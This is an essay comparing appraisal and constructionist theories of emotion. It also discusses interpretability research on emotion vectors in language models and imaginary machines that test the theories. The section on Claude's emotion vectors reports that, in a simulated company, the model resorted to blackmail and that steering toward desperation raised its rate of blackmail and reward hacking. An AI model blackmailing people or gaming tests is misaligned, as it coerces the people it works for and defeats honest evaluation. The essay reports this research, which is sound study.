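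But most appraisal theorists also make claims about the "how", meaning the steps in the process. Scherer says that the check for novelty produces its result before the check for control, and that early results change the body before later ones arrive. Speed is a borderline case. Moors assigns the conditions under which a process can run, such as having little time, to the first level, so "appraisal can be fast" would belong there, while "novelty comes before control" belongs to the second. Brosch says that appraisal researchers have also started on the third level by looking for the brain regions that evaluate each criterion. In his view, both families already agree that the steps and the brain need studying.

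A bigger problem is that Barrett's steps imply a different account of what the mind computes. Suppose two women each lose a grandmother's ring they valued, and both judge that it is gone for good. In appraisal theory, as Moors describes it, learning can explain why each woman valued her ring, but the link between such a loss and sadness doesn't depend on learning. In Barrett's theory, people learn the link itself. A woman who grew up among people who respond to losses with anger might therefore be angry where the other is sad. A dimensional theorist would restate the claim in terms of action tendencies and bodily changes, but the two theories would still allow different outputs for the same input.

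Evidence from different cultures would test appraisal theories more severely than Barrett's theory. Moors notes that Barrett's theory can explain cultural variation but doesn't predict it. If people everywhere were afraid of danger, Barrett could say that they had all learned to link danger with fear. If people in two cultures appraised an event alike but reacted differently, that would be a problem for appraisal theories.

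In 2009, Moors found that appraisal theorists and Barrett largely agreed about mechanisms, the "how" of emotion. This is nearly the reverse of the proposed division. Scherer and Barrett had both adopted models in which many pieces of information constrain each other until they settle into a stable result, much as someone solving a crossword adjusts each answer to fit the ones that cross it. Barrett has since put prediction at the center of her theory, so the agreement is probably weaker now.

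### Banning the disputed words

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers tests whether a dispute is about words by asking, roughly, whether the people in it would agree once they gave the key word the same meaning. Astronomers who agree on what "planet" means will agree on whether Pluto is one, but people who agree on what "killed" means may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

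Emotion theorists have disagreed for over a century about what "emotion" means. Chalmers's test avoids this problem by banning the word. If the two sides can still find a sentence they disagree about, and it captures part of the original dispute, the dispute is not only about the word. If they can't find one, the dispute is probably only about the word.

The old debate between Zajonc and Lazarus about whether emotion requires cognition illustrates the test. Psychologists use "cognition" broadly for any process that involves mental representations, and more narrowly for conscious or rule-based processes. Without the word, Zajonc and Lazarus could have agreed that people can come to like something they have never consciously identified, but still disagreed about whether the mind must first process it unconsciously. So their debate was partly verbal, but it also involved a factual question.

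The same test can be applied by anyone to the main disputes between appraisal and construction theorists.

**Is appraisal part of an emotion?** Scherer counts appraisal as part of the emotion and Frijda (in 1986) did not. Their disagreement is verbal, because both could agree that the woman's judgment that she has little control makes her want to run. Russell would say that the judgment has only a weak effect, so he and Scherer would still disagree if neither used the word "emotion".

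**Does a person have to categorize her state to be afraid?** If this question is asked without the words "afraid", "fear" and "emotion", Russell and Scherer have little left to dispute, because they agree that the rest of the episode can occur without categorization.

Barrett's term "emotion concept" contains one of the banned words, but a description can replace it: the knowledge the woman has gained by treating certain past episodes as one kind. Suppose she had never grouped those episodes together but judged the street to be just as dangerous. Scherer would expect her body to prepare in the same way, but Barrett, on the bolder reading of her claim, would not, so they still disagree when the banned words are removed.

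Moors and Barrett's disagreement about whether the brain's prediction is an appraisal is mostly verbal. Both could accept that the woman's brain represents a possible attack as bad for her before she hears anything, if the claim were made without the word "appraisal". The order in which Scherer's checks occur is still a factual question.

The test has limits, because a theorist can always object that the replacement sentence leaves out what she cared about, and sometimes she will be right. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof, because they are accusing careful people of arguing about nothing. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, points out that if a dispute really is verbal, the right response is to declare it over. A mistaken diagnosis could therefore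 end research that was worth doing. Scherer's suggestion that many differences between emotion theories are terminological needs support for each difference he has in mind.

Even a purely verbal dispute can matter because, as Chalmers allows, what people apply a word to may be a serious practical question. For example, if a clinic treats only patients with an excessive fear, its doctors need to decide what counts as fear, even if they agree about each patient's heart rate and behavior.

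### Moors's neutral vocabulary

Moors prefers to avoid the disputed words altogether when she compares mechanisms. She considers "perception", "appraisal" and "categorization" interchangeable names, because each process takes some input and produces a representation with some content. To compare two theories, one should ask what goes in, what comes out and which operations lie in between. For the woman in the street, the answers might be:

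| Name of the process | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The sound and what she already knows | "Quick steps, close behind me" |
| Appraisal | The sound, her goals and her expectations | "Bad for me and hard to control" |
| Categorization, in Russell's theory | Her core affect and her surroundings | "I'm afraid" |

"Interchangeable" is too strong, since the outputs differ. Walking and flying both take people from one place to another, but the words aren't interchangeable. Moors's point is better put as a warning that naming a process explains nothing until a theorist has filled in the other columns.

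Her vocabulary is more useful for a second distinction, between two steps that lead from a situation to an emotional episode. *Extraction* gets information out of the situation, and *translation* turns that information into action tendencies, bodily changes and the other components of the episode. Perception, appraisal and categorization are all kinds of extraction. Scherer and Barrett can agree that a brain extracts both "hard to control" and "fear", and still disagree about which of these it translates into a racing heart.

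Put this way, the dispute is about what causes bodily changes and action tendencies, which researchers can study without settling what an emotion is.

The vocabulary is not completely neutral, though. One could list Barrett's predictions as outputs, with memory and the body's state a moment earlier as inputs. But a theorist who divided the process into extraction followed by translation would be taking a side, because Barrett thinks the same predictions both give sensations their meaning and prepare the body.

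### Choosing which theories to compare

Some apparent agreements and disagreements come from the choice of theorists rather than from facts, words or levels of explanation. Brosch thinks psychologists both overstate and understate the contrast between appraisal and construction theories. Taking Roseman as the typical appraisal theorist makes the contrast look too sharp. Taking Ortony, Clore and Collins as typical nearly removes both the contrast and the claim that appraisals cause emotions.

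Brosch also matches parts of one family of theories to parts of the other. A quick first evaluation changes the woman's body. Her experience of this change resembles core affect, and her later evaluations, which take the change into account, somewhat resemble Barrett's conceptual act. The first comparison holds up fairly well, although core affect can also come from tiredness, without any evaluation of an event. The second is weaker, because a later evaluation might conclude that she can't cope without using the concept of fear, whereas Barrett's conceptual act requires an emotion concept. So Brosch is right that the two families differ less than they seem to, but some of the remaining difference is more than terminology.

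Barrett considers the usual grouping into basic emotion, appraisal and construction theories one of the largest barriers to progress in the field. She argues that such groupings depend on a theorist's purpose, and Moors's work supports this. In her 2009 review, Moors was comparing accounts of what causes emotion, so she discussed Barrett's theory separately from Stanley Schachter's, although others often group the two because both combine a bodily state with its interpretation. She warned that a different principle would produce different groups. In 2017, when she was interested in skepticism about emotion, she grouped Scherer with Russell.

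This is a good reason to say who belongs to the two families, and why it matters, when asking whether they have converged. But it is no reason to think that disagreements between the theories themselves depend on how we group them. Two theories that make incompatible claims conflict however they are classified, just as two history books that give different dates for the same battle conflict wherever they are shelved.

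Barrett also says that scientists stipulate definitions of emotion rather than discover them. If her own theory defines "fear" as a state that the brain constructs with the concept of fear, then nobody can discover that fear requires the concept. Researchers could, however, discover that the concept changes what the heart and muscles do.

### The disagreements sorted

The table below separates questions that theorists often conflate. Factual disagreements may still be hard to resolve because, as Barrett notes, emotion theorists disagree about which observations count as evidence.

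| Disagreement | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is appraisal part of an emotion or only its cause? | Verbal | Theorists can draw the boundary differently and agree about what the appraisal does |
| How strongly do appraisals affect the body and action tendencies? | Factual | Scherer and Russell expect links of different strength |
| Do the appraisal checks deliver their results in a fixed order? | Factual | Scherer makes a claim about steps that other theorists reject at the same level |
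| Do appraisals have the same effects whatever a person has learned about emotions? | Factual | Appraisal theorists and Barrett allow different outputs for the same input |
| Does knowledge of past fear help prepare the body? | Factual | Scherer and Barrett still disagree when they can't use the word "fear" |
| If someone's body, urges and feelings are the same without the concept of fear, is she afraid? | Verbal | Nothing is left to disagree about except the word |
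| Is a prediction that something bad may happen an appraisal? | Verbal, between Moors and Barrett | Both can accept that the brain represents the possible event as bad |
| Should a theory state which situations cause fear, or how the brain produces it? | Level | Both answers can be true, provided the steps produce the stated pattern |
| Do appraisals describe an experience or produce it? | Level, if the descriptive theorist leaves the process open | A description of the woman's experience doesn't compete with an account of its causes |
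| Do episodes in which much is at stake have enough in common to support generalizations? | Factual | Researchers can compare their effects on memory, attention and judgment |
| Should scientists keep "emotion" as the name for those episodes? | Verbal | The answer depends on what they want the word to do |
| Do generating and regulating an emotion involve the same steps? | Factual | Gross's description of the problem is compatible with one mechanism or two |
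| Do appraisal and construction theories form one family or two? | Verbal | The answer depends on which similarities matter for the purpose at hand |

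## Appraisal and emotion concepts found inside language models

Researchers can do something close to changing one appraisal or emotion concept in a language model while leaving everything else alone, which they can't do in a person. A language model is a computer program trained on huge amounts of writing to predict how a text continues. Such experiments can show what a program can learn about emotions from text, and how appraisals and emotion concepts are related in what it has learned, but they can't settle how people's emotions work.

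### Finding a direction and pushing along it

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each word or piece of a word. To find a pattern that stands for fear, researchers can average these lists over many texts about frightened people and subtract the average over other texts.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 5) for stories about fear and (1, 4) for other stories. The difference, (2, 1), is the *direction* for fear, also called its vector. To measure how well a new passage matches it, researchers multiply each of the passage's numbers by the corresponding number in the direction and add the results. A passage with activity (6, 2) scores 6 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14, while one with activity (1, 2) scores 4.

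Researchers can also *steer* the model by adding the direction to its activity while it runs. Adding (2, 1) to (1, 2) gives (3, 3), which raises the score from 4 to 9, and the later layers work from the changed numbers. Subtracting the direction weakens fear. Reading the score is a form of decoding and has the same weaknesses as decoding emotions from brain scans. Steering gives stronger evidence because it tests whether the direction affects what the model writes.

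### The emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this method to the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes the procedure. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. The researchers told it not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over the stories about other emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral dialogues.

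The resulting vectors form a map much like Russell's. According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), the main axis on which they differ correlates .81 with ratings of the emotions' pleasantness, and the second .66 with ratings of their activation.

Sofroniew and colleagues think a vector's activity tracks whichever emotion concept matters at that point for processing the text and predicting what comes next. It doesn't indicate a lasting mood. If an angry customer writes to a calm assistant, the relevant emotion depends on who is speaking. The model has one set of representations for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's.

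Steering changed what Claude did in tests. Goldenberg and Gross report that in a simulated company, Claude resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of cases. The rate rose to 72 percent when the researchers strengthened the vector for "desperate" and weakened the one for "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite. Steering toward "desperate" also increased reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

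Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions". They mean that Claude, playing its Assistant character, behaves in some ways like a person influenced by an emotion, and that representations of emotion concepts help cause this behavior. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) quotes their caution that the results are not evidence that models "feel or experience emotions in the way humans do".

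### How much of this is vocabulary

A story about desperation that never uses the word still contains related words. In one of the original stories, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. Barenholtz therefore tried to decode emotions with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged these lists over each story, ignoring word order, so the method could not capture the plot.

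He used 709 stories about 12 emotions, which a different model had written following Anthropic's instructions. On new topics, the static vectors gave the right emotion for 41 to 51 percent of stories, compared with 8 percent by chance. Even using only the vector for each emotion's name, without any training stories, gave the right answer 28 to 33 percent of the time.

So being able to read an emotion off a model's activity is weak evidence that the model represents more than a vocabulary. Barenholtz did not test Claude itself, and he acknowledges that static vectors can't reproduce the steering results or the results from scenarios in which a single quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same. For example, a lost hiker might have enough water for three days or for three hours.

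The subtraction also affects what a vector seems to stand for. Barenholtz re-examines a study of pain by Tagliabue and colleagues, who measured how similar their pain direction was to fear, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was .12 when the texts they subtracted included frightening ones, but .58 when they were all neutral. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over other emotions, so their vector for fear probably leaves out much of what fear shares with those emotions, and the 171 emotions may look more distinct in Claude than they are.

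Vocabulary may also explain the effects of steering. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* describes work by Sun and colleagues on three smaller models, in which steering toward more or less activation changed how often the models refused requests or flattered users. Sun and colleagues suggest that words typical of refusals lie in the unpleasant, low-activation part of the map, so steering directly makes those words more or less likely. This is plausible for refusals, which often start with stock phrases, but less convincing for blackmail, which requires a plan.

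A strong push in any direction might also disturb a model, so *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares emotion directions with 50 random directions of the same length. It also removes the emotion-related part of a model's activity and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing a random part. These controls are useful, but a random direction probably doesn't represent any concept, so a stricter test would compare emotion directions with directions for other meaningful concepts, such as urgency.

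### Replications in other models

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* reports the same map of pleasantness and activation in models other than Claude. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models it tested, the smallest of which was GPT-2. But it mainly measured how much the target emotion's activation rose, which is a much easier test to pass than changing how often a model resorts to blackmail. The rise ranged from under 20 to over 7,500, mostly because of differences in the overall shape of the models' activity rather than in how strongly they represented emotions.

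*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applies Anthropic's method to a base version of Google's Gemma 2, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. It accepts pleasantness or activation as a separate axis only if the axis is stable across different layers and numbers of emotions. A base model is a good choice because it has no trained Assistant character, so any map of emotions in it must come from learning to predict text.

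### Changing an appraisal inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion concepts, and Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) also looked for appraisals in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave ten models the event descriptions that Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger had collected, and asked each model to name the writer's emotion. They then studied only the descriptions for which the model's answer matched the writer's.

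The emotion became readable around the middle layers in every model. In the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, the signal peaked by layer 10 of 16. To check that these layers mattered, the researchers copied activity from the model's run on one description into its run on another. Copying in the early layers had no effect, but from about layer 10 on, the model usually gave the second description the first one's emotion.

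For the appraisals, the researchers worked out which direction in the model's activity best predicted the writers' ratings on each criterion. They then added these directions to the activity at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, with these results:

| Change to the appraisal | Emotions the model named more often |
|---|---|
| Someone else more responsible | Anger |
| Someone else less responsible | Guilt |
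| More pleasant | Joy, pride |
| Less pleasant | Sadness, guilt, anger |

An appraisal theorist would predict these changes. The same push in earlier layers produced no sensible pattern, and in later layers it had no effect.

Tak and colleagues caution that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions in the model. This is a serious possibility because the direction for "someone else is responsible" resembles the direction for anger. If the similarity were .3, pushing the model's activity 10 units along the first direction would also move it 3 units along the second. The researchers removed each appraisal's overlap with the other appraisals, but not its overlap with the emotions. A stricter test would remove that too and check whether the model still named anger more often.

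The relation between the appraisal and emotion directions is also hard to interpret. They are most similar in the early layers, which Tak and colleagues take as a sign that appraisals are a foundation for emotions in the model. But the appraisals are hard to detect in those layers and become clear only in later layers.

Even a clear result would only show how a model infers another person's emotion. Russell and Barrett would both expect a program trained on human writing to associate being wronged with anger, as people's own scripts and concepts do.

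### Whether predictions follow changed appraisals

Researchers can also change an appraisal in the text a model reads. In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 people to describe a recent emotional event and explain how they had appraised it. For 500 of the stories, five observers each explained how they thought the writer had appraised the event. When a writer and an observer disagreed about an appraisal, the researchers kept the story but replaced the writer's explanation with the observer's.

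A woman whose flight was canceled might write that she could do nothing about it, while an observer writes that she could have taken the train. If a model's predictions depend on appraisals, replacing her account with the observer's should raise the model's estimate of how much control she had and change the emotions it predicts.

The appraisals predicted by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 followed such changes moderately to strongly on most criteria. Those of a small Llama model and one trained for counseling followed them less, and those of EmoLLaMA, a model trained on emotion data, hardly followed them at all. In most models, predicted emotional intensity followed the changes, especially those in goal congruence.

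The Llama model was nearly as good as Claude at naming unpleasant emotions, but the swaps affected its predictions much less. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model used appraisals to reach it. Sensitivity to the swaps isn't proof either, because the two explanations may also differ in tone or mention feelings. The researchers say the test doesn't prove causal reasoning.

The models had the most trouble with accountability, control and certainty, the criteria that often separate one unpleasant emotion from another. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) found a similar weakness using 432 stories in which two people agree to cooperate and one or both may break the agreement. The models' ratings of the characters' emotions depended on the outcome and on fairness, but hardly on who was accountable. One model gave high anger ratings whenever the story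 mentioned unfairness, whatever the outcome.

This seems to conflict with Tak and colleagues' finding that changing a model's internal representation of who was responsible could shift it between anger and guilt. But changing a model internally can affect it much more than a sentence in a story does. A model may represent responsibility in a usable form and still rely on it little in its ordinary answers. Yeo and Jaidka also took their correct answers from appraisal theory rather than from people, and tested older models than *CAREBench* did.

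### Emotion concepts with sharper boundaries than people's

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) compares eight models with 72 people in the United States on 270 short scenarios covering 15 emotions. Each scenario named the emotion, as in "Imagine that you recently... and you felt guilty". People and models rated the situation on 17 appraisal dimensions from Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 study. The comparison uses the models' answers, not their internal activity.

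The models and the people agreed on the broad relations among the emotions, but the models' ratings varied less within each emotion and differed more between emotions. A program that used the ratings to distinguish between two emotions was right about 76 percent of the time with people's ratings and 94 to 97 percent of the time with the models' ratings, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models also agreed with one another about the typical profile of an emotion more than different groups of people did.

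The human ratings vary partly because they pool many people, each of whom rated only 30 scenarios, whereas each model rated all 270. The researchers report that their results hold when they control for sampling noise. When they removed the emotion word from the models' instructions, the models' ratings were still more categorical than those of people who had seen the word. Giving the models different nationalities to play made almost no difference.

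In checkpoints from one family of models, variety within an emotion was already low at the earliest training stage tested, before any training as an assistant. The models may therefore have acquired their narrow concepts by learning to predict text.

The models' answers are closer to the typical profiles of a discrete appraisal theory than to the varied instances in Barrett's theory. A psychologist who used a language model in place of human participants might therefore find more support for discrete theories than human answers would provide.

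### Representing an emotion and being in one

Like the readers who work out Othello's jealousy, a novelist can represent a character's fear and stay perfectly calm. If she is afraid herself, the fear concerns *her* situation and changes what *she* is ready to do. Most of the results from language models concern the first kind of case:

| Result | Whose emotion it concerns | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
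| Emotion vectors in Claude, and the maps in other models | Characters and speakers in a text | Concepts |
| Decoding with static word vectors | Characters in a story | Concepts |
| Steering Claude toward desperation | The Assistant that Claude plays, so possibly a state of the model | Concepts |
| Steering in smaller models | No one in particular | Concepts |
| Changing appraisals inside Llama | The writer of a description | Both |
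| Swapping explanations of appraisals | The writer of a story | Both |
| Stories about broken agreements | A character | Both |
| Sharper boundaries between emotions | Someone the model is told to imagine being | Both |

The steering experiments on Claude offer the best candidate for a state of the model itself, but *Do bots feel bad?* points out that Claude uses the same vectors for the Assistant, the user, role-played characters and people in stories. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the vectors for the present speaker overlap with those from third-person stories, and concludes that the evidence concerns emotion concepts rather than complete emotions. Goldenberg and Gross also think the vectors may be knowledge about emotions.

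The comparison with a novelist is imperfect, however, because a novelist can write about a blackmailer without blackmailing anyone, whereas Claude is acting when it writes as the Assistant. If a representation of the Assistant as desperate makes blackmail more likely, it has one of the effects that desperation has in people, whether or not Claude is desperate at all. This is roughly what Sofroniew and colleagues mean by "functional".

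To test whether it matters whose desperation the model represents, an experimenter could strengthen desperation in its representation of the present speaker on some runs and of the other speaker on others. If blackmail increased only in the first case, the effect would depend on representing the *Assistant* as desperate. If it increased equally in both, the vector might just be making the whole exchange more dramatic.

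To connect this with appraisal, she would change the Assistant's situation instead of the vectors, for instance by giving it either one way to complete its task or several, in nearly the same words. She could measure whether the model represented less control, whether desperation rose, and whether the Assistant acted differently. She could then cancel the change in the representation of control and see whether the other two changes disappeared. This would test whether an appraisal of the Assistant's own situation helps produce its desperation, which experiments on other people's emotions cannot test.

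## Machines on which the theories would disagree

Even if an experiment showed that a language model's evaluation of its own situation made it act desperately, Scherer and Barrett might disagree about whether the model had an emotion, because they set different conditions for having one. The disagreement is easiest to see in machines that meet only some of these conditions, and four imaginary examples follow.

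### Four machines

The *courier* is a robot that carries parcels through the streets at night. Its goals are to deliver the parcel and to avoid damage. When its microphones pick up footsteps, it scores them for goal relevance, goal congruence, expectedness and its own control. High relevance turns its cameras toward the sound, halts its route planning and speeds up its next decision. Low control makes it readier to drive away. It rescores the footsteps as they come closer or turn off. Nothing in it represents fear or any other emotion, and its battery outlasts every shift, so it has no bodily needs to manage.

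The *chatbot* is a language model with emotion concepts like those researchers found in Claude, and these influence what it writes. It has no body, nothing it must keep within limits, and no task that could go badly for it. (A model that runs a company's email and faces being shut down is a harder case, because it has a task that can fail.)

The *edited robot* started with everything the courier has, plus a simulated body and emotion concepts that it applied to itself. Engineers then removed the concepts. The robot still evaluates events as before and is ready to do the same things, but it can't treat its own state, or anyone else's, as fear.

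The *forager* is a simulated animal in a simulated forest. It has to keep its energy and temperature within limits and avoid injury, and it has a running signal for how well off and how activated it is. Without ever encountering a word for an emotion, it learns to group past episodes by what helped. It groups hawks with hailstorms, which look nothing alike, because getting under cover helped with both. When the sky darkens, it uses this group to predict what its body will need, then raises its heart rate and gets ready to run before anything has happened.

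### What each theorist would conclude

Scherer has come closest to answering, in his chapter in *A Blueprint for Affective Computing* (2010). He describes "service robots", which only have to recognize a user's emotion and show a suitable one, such as regret at having to refuse a request. He says they are not supposed to have any emotion. In people, he distinguishes *push effects*, in which inner processes automatically change the face and voice, from *pull effects*, in which people fit their expression to custom or strategy. A service robot has only pull effects, and the chatbot's sympathy seems to be one too.

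Scherer then discusses agents that could have emotions, "albeit only virtual or artificial ones". They would need a complete emotional architecture, in which several components change together and feed back into the evaluation. The edited robot could qualify, because Scherer treats naming an emotion as optional. So could the forager, although it evaluates fewer things. The courier is a borderline case, since it has no bodily component and no norms. This passage is limited evidence of Scherer's view, however, because he describes the aim more modestly in the abstract of his 2009 paper, as an agent that can *display* humanlike emotions.

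Moors also treats labeling as optional, and she defines the mechanisms behind action by what they represent, so a machine could have them. But she rejects emotion as a scientific category and would not give a yes-or-no answer about whether these machines have emotions. She would expect people to call the courier's and the forager's episodes more emotional when more was at stake for the machine, and nothing is at stake for the chatbot.

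For Ortony and Clore, fear is displeasure at the prospect of an undesirable event. The courier represents a possible attack as bad for its goals, so its state has the structure of fear. The forager has only undirected affect when it is low on energy, but when it expects a hawk, its affect is about something. The chatbot can work out what a frightened person feels without being displeased about anything itself. But Ortony and Clore describe affect as a good or bad *feeling*, so they would have to decide whether an evaluation that nobody feels is affect.

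Russell would examine each machine's components. The forager's running signal is a fair stand-in for core affect, and the edited robot's simulated body could supply one too. The courier has evaluations and urges but no general state for them to change. The chatbot has something like a script for fear but no core affect, so it has nothing to categorize if it writes that it is afraid.

Barrett's conditions exclude the courier, which has no emotion concepts; the chatbot, which has no body for its concepts to regulate; and the edited robot, which has lost the concepts it needs. The forager is harder to classify, because its category of hawks and hailstorms is a concept in Barrett's broad sense but not a folk concept such as "fear".

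Barrett's objection to dedicated appraisal mechanisms would not show that the courier lacks emotion. Its engineers gave it such mechanisms. If brains have none, the courier is a poor model of a person, but it might still have an emotion of its own. To rule that out, Barrett needs her further claim that having an emotion requires a concept.

The first row of the table gives the theorists' own statements, which are mostly about people. All the verdicts below it are inferences.

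| | Scherer | Moors | Ortony and Clore | Russell | Barrett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own statement** | Agents with a complete emotional architecture could have artificial emotions | Labeling is unnecessary, and emotion is not a scientific kind | An emotion is good or bad affect about something | Emotion is not a scientific kind, and experiencing oneself as afraid takes a concept | An emotion requires an emotion concept |
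| **Courier** (inferred) | Perhaps a simple one | No yes or no; more emotional in the everyday sense when more is at stake | Yes, if its evaluation counts as affect | Appraisal and action without core affect | No |
| **Chatbot** (inferred) | No | No yes or no; nothing is at stake for it | No | A script with no core affect to categorize | No |
| **Edited robot** (inferred) | Yes, if its components become coupled | Same as the courier | Yes, if its evaluation counts as affect | Most of an episode, without the experience of being afraid | No |
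| **Forager** (inferred) | Yes, if its components become coupled | Same as the courier | Yes, when its affect is about something | Core affect and action, probably without the experience of being afraid | Yes on a broad reading of "emotion concept", no on a narrow one |

### Goldenberg and Gross's two functions

Goldenberg and Gross judge Claude by two functions that they think emotions serve: interpreting a situation in context, and reorganizing the rest of the person's processing around that interpretation. Fear, for example, narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions about it and affects what people remember. Anger makes people more ready to approach and more sensitive to broken norms. These changes last longer than a reflex but not as long as a mood.

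Goldenberg and Gross compare a machine to a group of people under threat, whose attention narrows and whose decisions speed up although the fear is not in any single body. If a language model showed sustained changes of this kind, they write, "we're ready to say that they have emotions." They don't require the machine to have a face, a racing heart or conscious feeling.

They draw on both families of theories. They take the requirement for interpretation from appraisal theory, citing Scherer and Ellsworth, and their requirement for reorganization resembles Scherer's coordinated components. Their evidence about the brain comes from the constructionists Barrett and Lindquist. But neither requirement mentions an emotion concept, so the courier and the edited robot would probably meet both, and the resulting verdicts are closer to Scherer's.

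They find the evidence on Claude mixed for both functions, partly because each pass through the network has a fixed structure, so they see no narrowing of attention and no faster pathways. But a fixed structure doesn't rule these out. A person's nerve connections hardly change during a two-second fright either, but the activity running through them does. A language model recalculates for each text how much weight to give each earlier word, so its attention could narrow onto a threat in that sense. A model that reasons in writing before it acts could reason for longer or shorter. What it has written also remains part of its input, so a change could outlast whatever caused it. Whether Claude's emotion concepts do any of this would have to be measured.

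A better objection, from Goldenberg and Gross, is that these concepts affect Claude's output in the same way as any other feature of the context. An experimenter could test this by strengthening the concept "desperate" on some runs and "formal" on others, by amounts that change the wording equally. If both had the same effect on attention and on the length of the reasoning, Goldenberg and Gross would be right.

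### Whether a consistent pattern counts against emotion

Goldenberg and Gross also argue from the consistency of Claude's emotion vectors. In people, the same emotion goes with different brain patterns on different occasions. Claude's vector for fear is consistent, so they think it looks more like a learned meaning than an emotional process. They may be right, but the vector's consistency is a poor reason to think so.

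Researchers find the vector for an emotion by averaging over instances, so they get one vector per emotion however much the instances differ. Suppose three numbers describe a system's activity, and they are (4, 9, 0) when it is frightened by a spider and (4, 0, 7) when it is frightened by an exam. These average to (4, 4.5, 3.5). If its calm moments average (0, 4.5, 3.5), the vector for fear is the difference, (4, 0, 0). Both frights have a dot product of 16 with this vector, although they have little else in common.

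A stable concept can therefore be one ingredient of very different episodes. The woman in the street may have the same concept of fear when she hears footsteps and when she opens an exam paper, even though her pulse and urges differ. This fits Russell's theory, in which the script for fear can stay the same while the episodes vary. It fits Barrett's less easily, because she thinks of concepts as collections of varied instances with no common core. But she could treat the vector as a summary of such a collection, as an average height summarizes a crowd.

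Human emotions also show some pattern, since computer programs can tell them apart in brain scans better than chance. Goldenberg and Gross's two functions are interpreting a situation and reorganizing processing, and neither requires variability. A machine whose episodes of fear were all alike would differ from a person, but it could still do both.

They could reply that a system can have a concept without using it to construct an emotion. That is correct, and a better argument than the one from consistency. A system that merely understands the word "fear" would also have a consistent vector, so finding one is no evidence for an emotion. To show that the concept contributes to varied episodes, a researcher would have to find that strengthening it has different effects in different situations. For instance, it might speed up the model's decision when there is an obvious way out and prolong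 its search when there isn't.

### The condition that changes the assessment most

Taken one at a time, the theorists' conditions sort the machines like this:

| Condition | Courier | Chatbot | Edited robot | Forager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion concepts | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Bodily affect, or a stand-in for it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinated change across components | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Yes |

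Requiring emotion concepts changes the assessment most. An evaluator who starts by requiring coordinated change and then switches to requiring bodily affect has to change her mind only about the courier. If she switches to requiring emotion concepts instead, she has to reject the courier and the edited robot, and the forager becomes a doubtful case. The chatbot meets this condition, though Barrett would still exclude it because she also requires a body.

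It also changes where an evaluator looks. A search for emotion vectors would find plenty in the chatbot and none in the courier, although the courier is the one that might bolt into traffic when someone comes up behind it.

The edited robot shows a limit to this, because if removing its concepts left its body, evaluations and urges as they were, Scherer and Barrett would disagree only about whether to use the word "emotion". The requirement makes a factual difference only in machines that work differently without their concepts. An evaluator should therefore remove the concepts, record how the machine regulates its body and what it is ready to do, including before any event, and compare the results with those of removing other concepts it uses as often. If little changed, Barrett's claim about what concepts do would not hold for that machine.

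The forager has no words for the evaluator to locate. The evaluator could instead introduce falling branches and see whether, after one bad experience, the forager treats them like hawks and hail and prepares its body in advance. If it does, that would show that it has a concept, but Barrett would have to say what makes a concept an emotion concept.

To show that a machine has bodily affect, the evaluator needs to find more than a battery gauge, which every phone has. She needs to find a general state that the machine has to regulate and that affects how it responds to unrelated things. She could secretly lower the forager's energy just before it meets a harmless new object. If it then avoided the object, and kept avoiding it once its energy was back to normal, it would have wrongly attributed the change in its state to the object, as the woman in the street might attribute the effects of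 a late coffee to the footsteps.

To test for coordinated change, the evaluator would record the courier's attention, decision speed and readiness to leave at moments that demand equal effort but differ in how much is at stake. Finding that these measures change together would prove little on its own. *A Blueprint for Affective Computing* describes an eighteenth-century automaton, built by Pierre and Henri-Louis Jaquet-Droz, of a lady playing the harmonium. She moved her head, eyes and lips and breathed in time with the feeling of the music, but clockwork produced all of these movements. So the evaluator also has to change what an event means to the machine. She could tell the courier that the person behind it is the one waiting for the parcel, then play the same footsteps. If its attention and readiness to leave no longer changed together, its evaluation of the footsteps had been driving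 those changes.

Scherer's distinction between push and pull suggests also checking whether a machine that talks shows signs of distress even when neither its instructions nor its audience call for them. If a chatbot sounds upset only when a user expects sympathy, its tone gives no reason to look for an underlying emotional state.

Moors and Russell deny that emotion is a scientific kind, but this affects these measurements very little. The evaluator would just not combine them into a verdict on whether the machine has emotions. She would instead report that the courier evaluates threats to itself, shifts its attention and tends to flee, and that it has no bodily needs or emotion concepts. That report is more useful than a yes or a no to someone deciding whether to allow the courier on the pavement.

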